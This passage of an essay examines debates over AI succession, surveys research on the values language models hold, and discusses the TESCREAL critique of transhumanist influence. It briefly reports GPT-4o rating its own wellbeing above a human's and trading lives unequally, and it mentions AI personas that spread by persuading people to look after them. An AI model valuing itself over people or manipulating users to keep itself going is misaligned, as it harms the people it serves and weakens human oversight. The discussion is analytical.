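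Another of the reader's objections is harder to answer. The writer who gave the forest example had defended a kind of territoriality, in which people may protect their own part of the world without justifying their goals in objective language. The reader asked why, if that is legitimate for people in general, it isn't legitimate for the companies that want to build AI, or for the AIs. A territorial principle needs boundaries that everyone can recognise, and the paperclip sect in Carlsmith's example acquired the galaxies even though it kept to its own backyards.

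Some critics reject the value criterion itself. One grants that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only biological humans have moral value, but she opposes succession anyway because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't let anyone sterilise her family to make room for kinder and cleverer people. She would accept a change like the gradual evolution of chimpanzees into humans, but not one in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. Even if the llamas shared every value the chimpanzees had, they would still be usurpers. Her view adds to the lineage criterion the condition that each generation should endorse the next, and she might even accept uploads if someone could simulate every intermediate life in full. This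 view is more defensible than the claim that genes are what makes us valuable, because it doesn't ask outsiders to agree. A commenter replied that he had a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him and worked hard to set it aside, so an instinct's strength is no reason to act on it. That is true, but most people endorse loyalty to their family when they think about it, unlike the urge to hurt opponents. Defenders of a successor would have to explain why someone who still wants human grandchildren after reflection is mistaken.

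### What language models inherit from human writing

Developers of language models now use something like culture and conditioning, Moravec's two routes for passing on human values. They train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it using ratings from people and other models. Researchers have only begun to find out which human values this training passes on.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for values in the choices that models make. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then gave every outcome a score so that the differences between scores predicted the choices as well as possible. No set of scores could have predicted random answers, but these scores predicted the models' choices quite well, and better for larger models, whose preferences were more consistent. The researchers also used the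 scores to calculate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted these preferences, and few people would endorse them on reflection, so training did not simply reproduce the considered values of the people who wrote the training text. The numbers need some caution, because a model that has to choose between two options will pick one even if it has no stable preference, and a small bias repeated over many questions can look like a firm exchange rate. A person forced to answer hundreds of questions about trading lives might also seem monstrous.

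*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the values Claude expresses in ordinary use. The researchers collected 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week of February 2025 and kept the roughly 308,000 that involved more than factual questions. Using a language model to label the values in Claude's replies, they identified 3,307. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the values that users expressed in about 28 per cent of the conversations and resisted them in about 3 per cent.

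Those common values are the virtues of a good employee. Moravec intended his robots to have the same sort, and the doubt about his design applies here too, because someone can serve people well without wanting what they want. The study also covers only what a model expresses while doing the job its makers trained it for, so it can't show what the same model would do if it had a great deal of power and nobody to help.

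GPT-4o's abstract choices look callous in one study, while Claude's conduct looks considerate in the other. Sasha Chislenko's arguments about the price of air contrasted with his generosity in a similar way. The difference between the two models may only reflect a difference between the companies that made them, but anyone who tested a single model by only one of these methods could get a very misleading idea of it. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

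Kulveit's essay suggests a further influence that Moravec partly foresaw. Companies favour models that appear harmless and content to serve, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. On less regulated parts of the internet, the personas that spread are the ones that persuade people to look after them. Either pressure could change what a model expresses even if human culture stayed the same. Machines trained on human writing have inherited much more of that culture than Moravec could have shown in 1988, including fluent knowledge of what people care about. Case C still depends on the machines caring about the same things, which has not been proven.

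### The TESCREAL thesis

The dispute over AI succession has revived interest in the origins of these ideas. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the race to build artificial general intelligence to seven interlocking ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They called the bundle TESCREAL, after the initials, and linked its origins to twentieth-century eugenics. Cosmism is the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe, and longtermism holds that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Globaia has turned the TESCREAL thesis into a field guide.

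There is good evidence that the idea of shared values descends from transhumanism. Yudkowsky argued for his ethical Powers on the Extropians' mailing list, where Finney and Hanson also wrote, and Hanson published in *Extropy*. The title of Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* echoes More's *Extropian Principles*. Yudkowsky helped Bostrom edit the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which called for a superintelligence with human-friendly values. A year later he used the FAQ's distinction between "human" and "humane" in his plan for the goals such a machine should have. Soares works at the institute Yudkowsky founded, and Christiano and Carlsmith developed their views partly in reply to these writers.

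The evidence of transhumanist influence is much weaker for today's successionists. Sutton repeats Moravec's comparison with children, and Faggella uses Moravec's phrase "worthy successor". But anyone who makes something that may outlast them could easily compare it to a child or an heir, and such an ordinary phrase is poor evidence of borrowing.

On a rival account, the value criterion comes from general moral philosophy and would have reached AI researchers without the transhumanists. The best evidence for this is in the transhumanists' own footnotes, which show that Bostrom took his theory of value from David Lewis and that More took his from Derek Parfit and Stephen White. None of these philosophers was writing about successors to humanity. Engineers also had their own source for the idea. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we use machines we cannot easily interrupt,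 we had better be sure that the purpose we put into them is the one we really desire. Someone who had read only Wiener and Lewis could have worked out most of Yudkowsky's proposal.

But they would have had less reason to apply it to the whole future. Lewis's theory defines what is a value for a particular person, and Wiener was worried about keeping a machine's purpose in line with its users'. Neither addressed whether humanity could end and still continue in something else. Moravec, More and Bostrom did, and their successors in alignment research took over that question more than any particular theory of value.

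Transhumanism is linked to eugenics at least through Julian Huxley, who gave it its best-known early definition and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Eugenicists ranked people by their supposed hereditary capacities, and the capacity criterion lends itself to a similar ranking, as Faggella's line about rodents shows. The value criterion is harder to connect with eugenics because it depends on neither heredity nor ability, so a kind machine and a kind person of modest intelligence would both meet it.

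Torres also argues that the word "successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley expect our species to disappear. Some want autonomous machines to displace us, but many others reject that view and want posthumans who are extensions of us. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist. Torres's examples of the second group are Sam Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and Amodei, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity to transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say that the biological species should die out. But Torres thinks posthumans would have no reason to keep people who were useless and took up resources, so anyone who works to create posthumans is in practice working towards the extinction of the biological species.

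That last step is a forecast about what posthumans would want. It holds if they value only usefulness, which is how Moravec's Exes behaved when they ate their neighbours. But the value criterion is meant to require successors who care about people who can do nothing for them, and the forecast fails for those successors. Torres could fairly reply that nobody knows how to guarantee such successors or stop their values drifting later. But that objection is about risk, and many of the people Torres criticises share it.

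Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* directs a similar charge at Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote a bestselling book against the race to superintelligence. It says they don't really care whether our species goes extinct. The charge has some basis, since both men would welcome a future full of minds very unlike ours. Yet both want to stop a project that they expect to kill everyone alive. The charge works only if "extinction" covers both a massacre and a slow change that each generation chooses, and people can fear the first and accept the second without hypocrisy.

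A similar problem affects the TESCREAL label, which Torres describes as a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview that also highlights its intellectual history. That history can explain only a limited amount about people who learned from the same sources and now disagree. It does not explain why Altman is trying to build superintelligence while Yudkowsky is trying to prevent it.

Adam Becker brought the criticism to a wider audience with *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which he attacks what he calls Silicon Valley's crusade to control humanity's fate. In *The penalty of Adams*, written for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) reviews it together with Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), which pairs transhumanists with antihumanists who think the planet would be better off without us. Ćirković calls the symmetry between the two groups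 false in his subtitle, and the value criterion partly supports him. An antihumanist and a transhumanist might both accept a future with no *Homo sapiens*, but the antihumanist hopes that human aims will disappear along with the species, which Bostrom or Yudkowsky would call a catastrophe. Faggella is harder to place, because he sounds like Kirsch's antihumanists when he complains of dumb apes but more like Bostrom when he asks for a successor that people would gladly choose.
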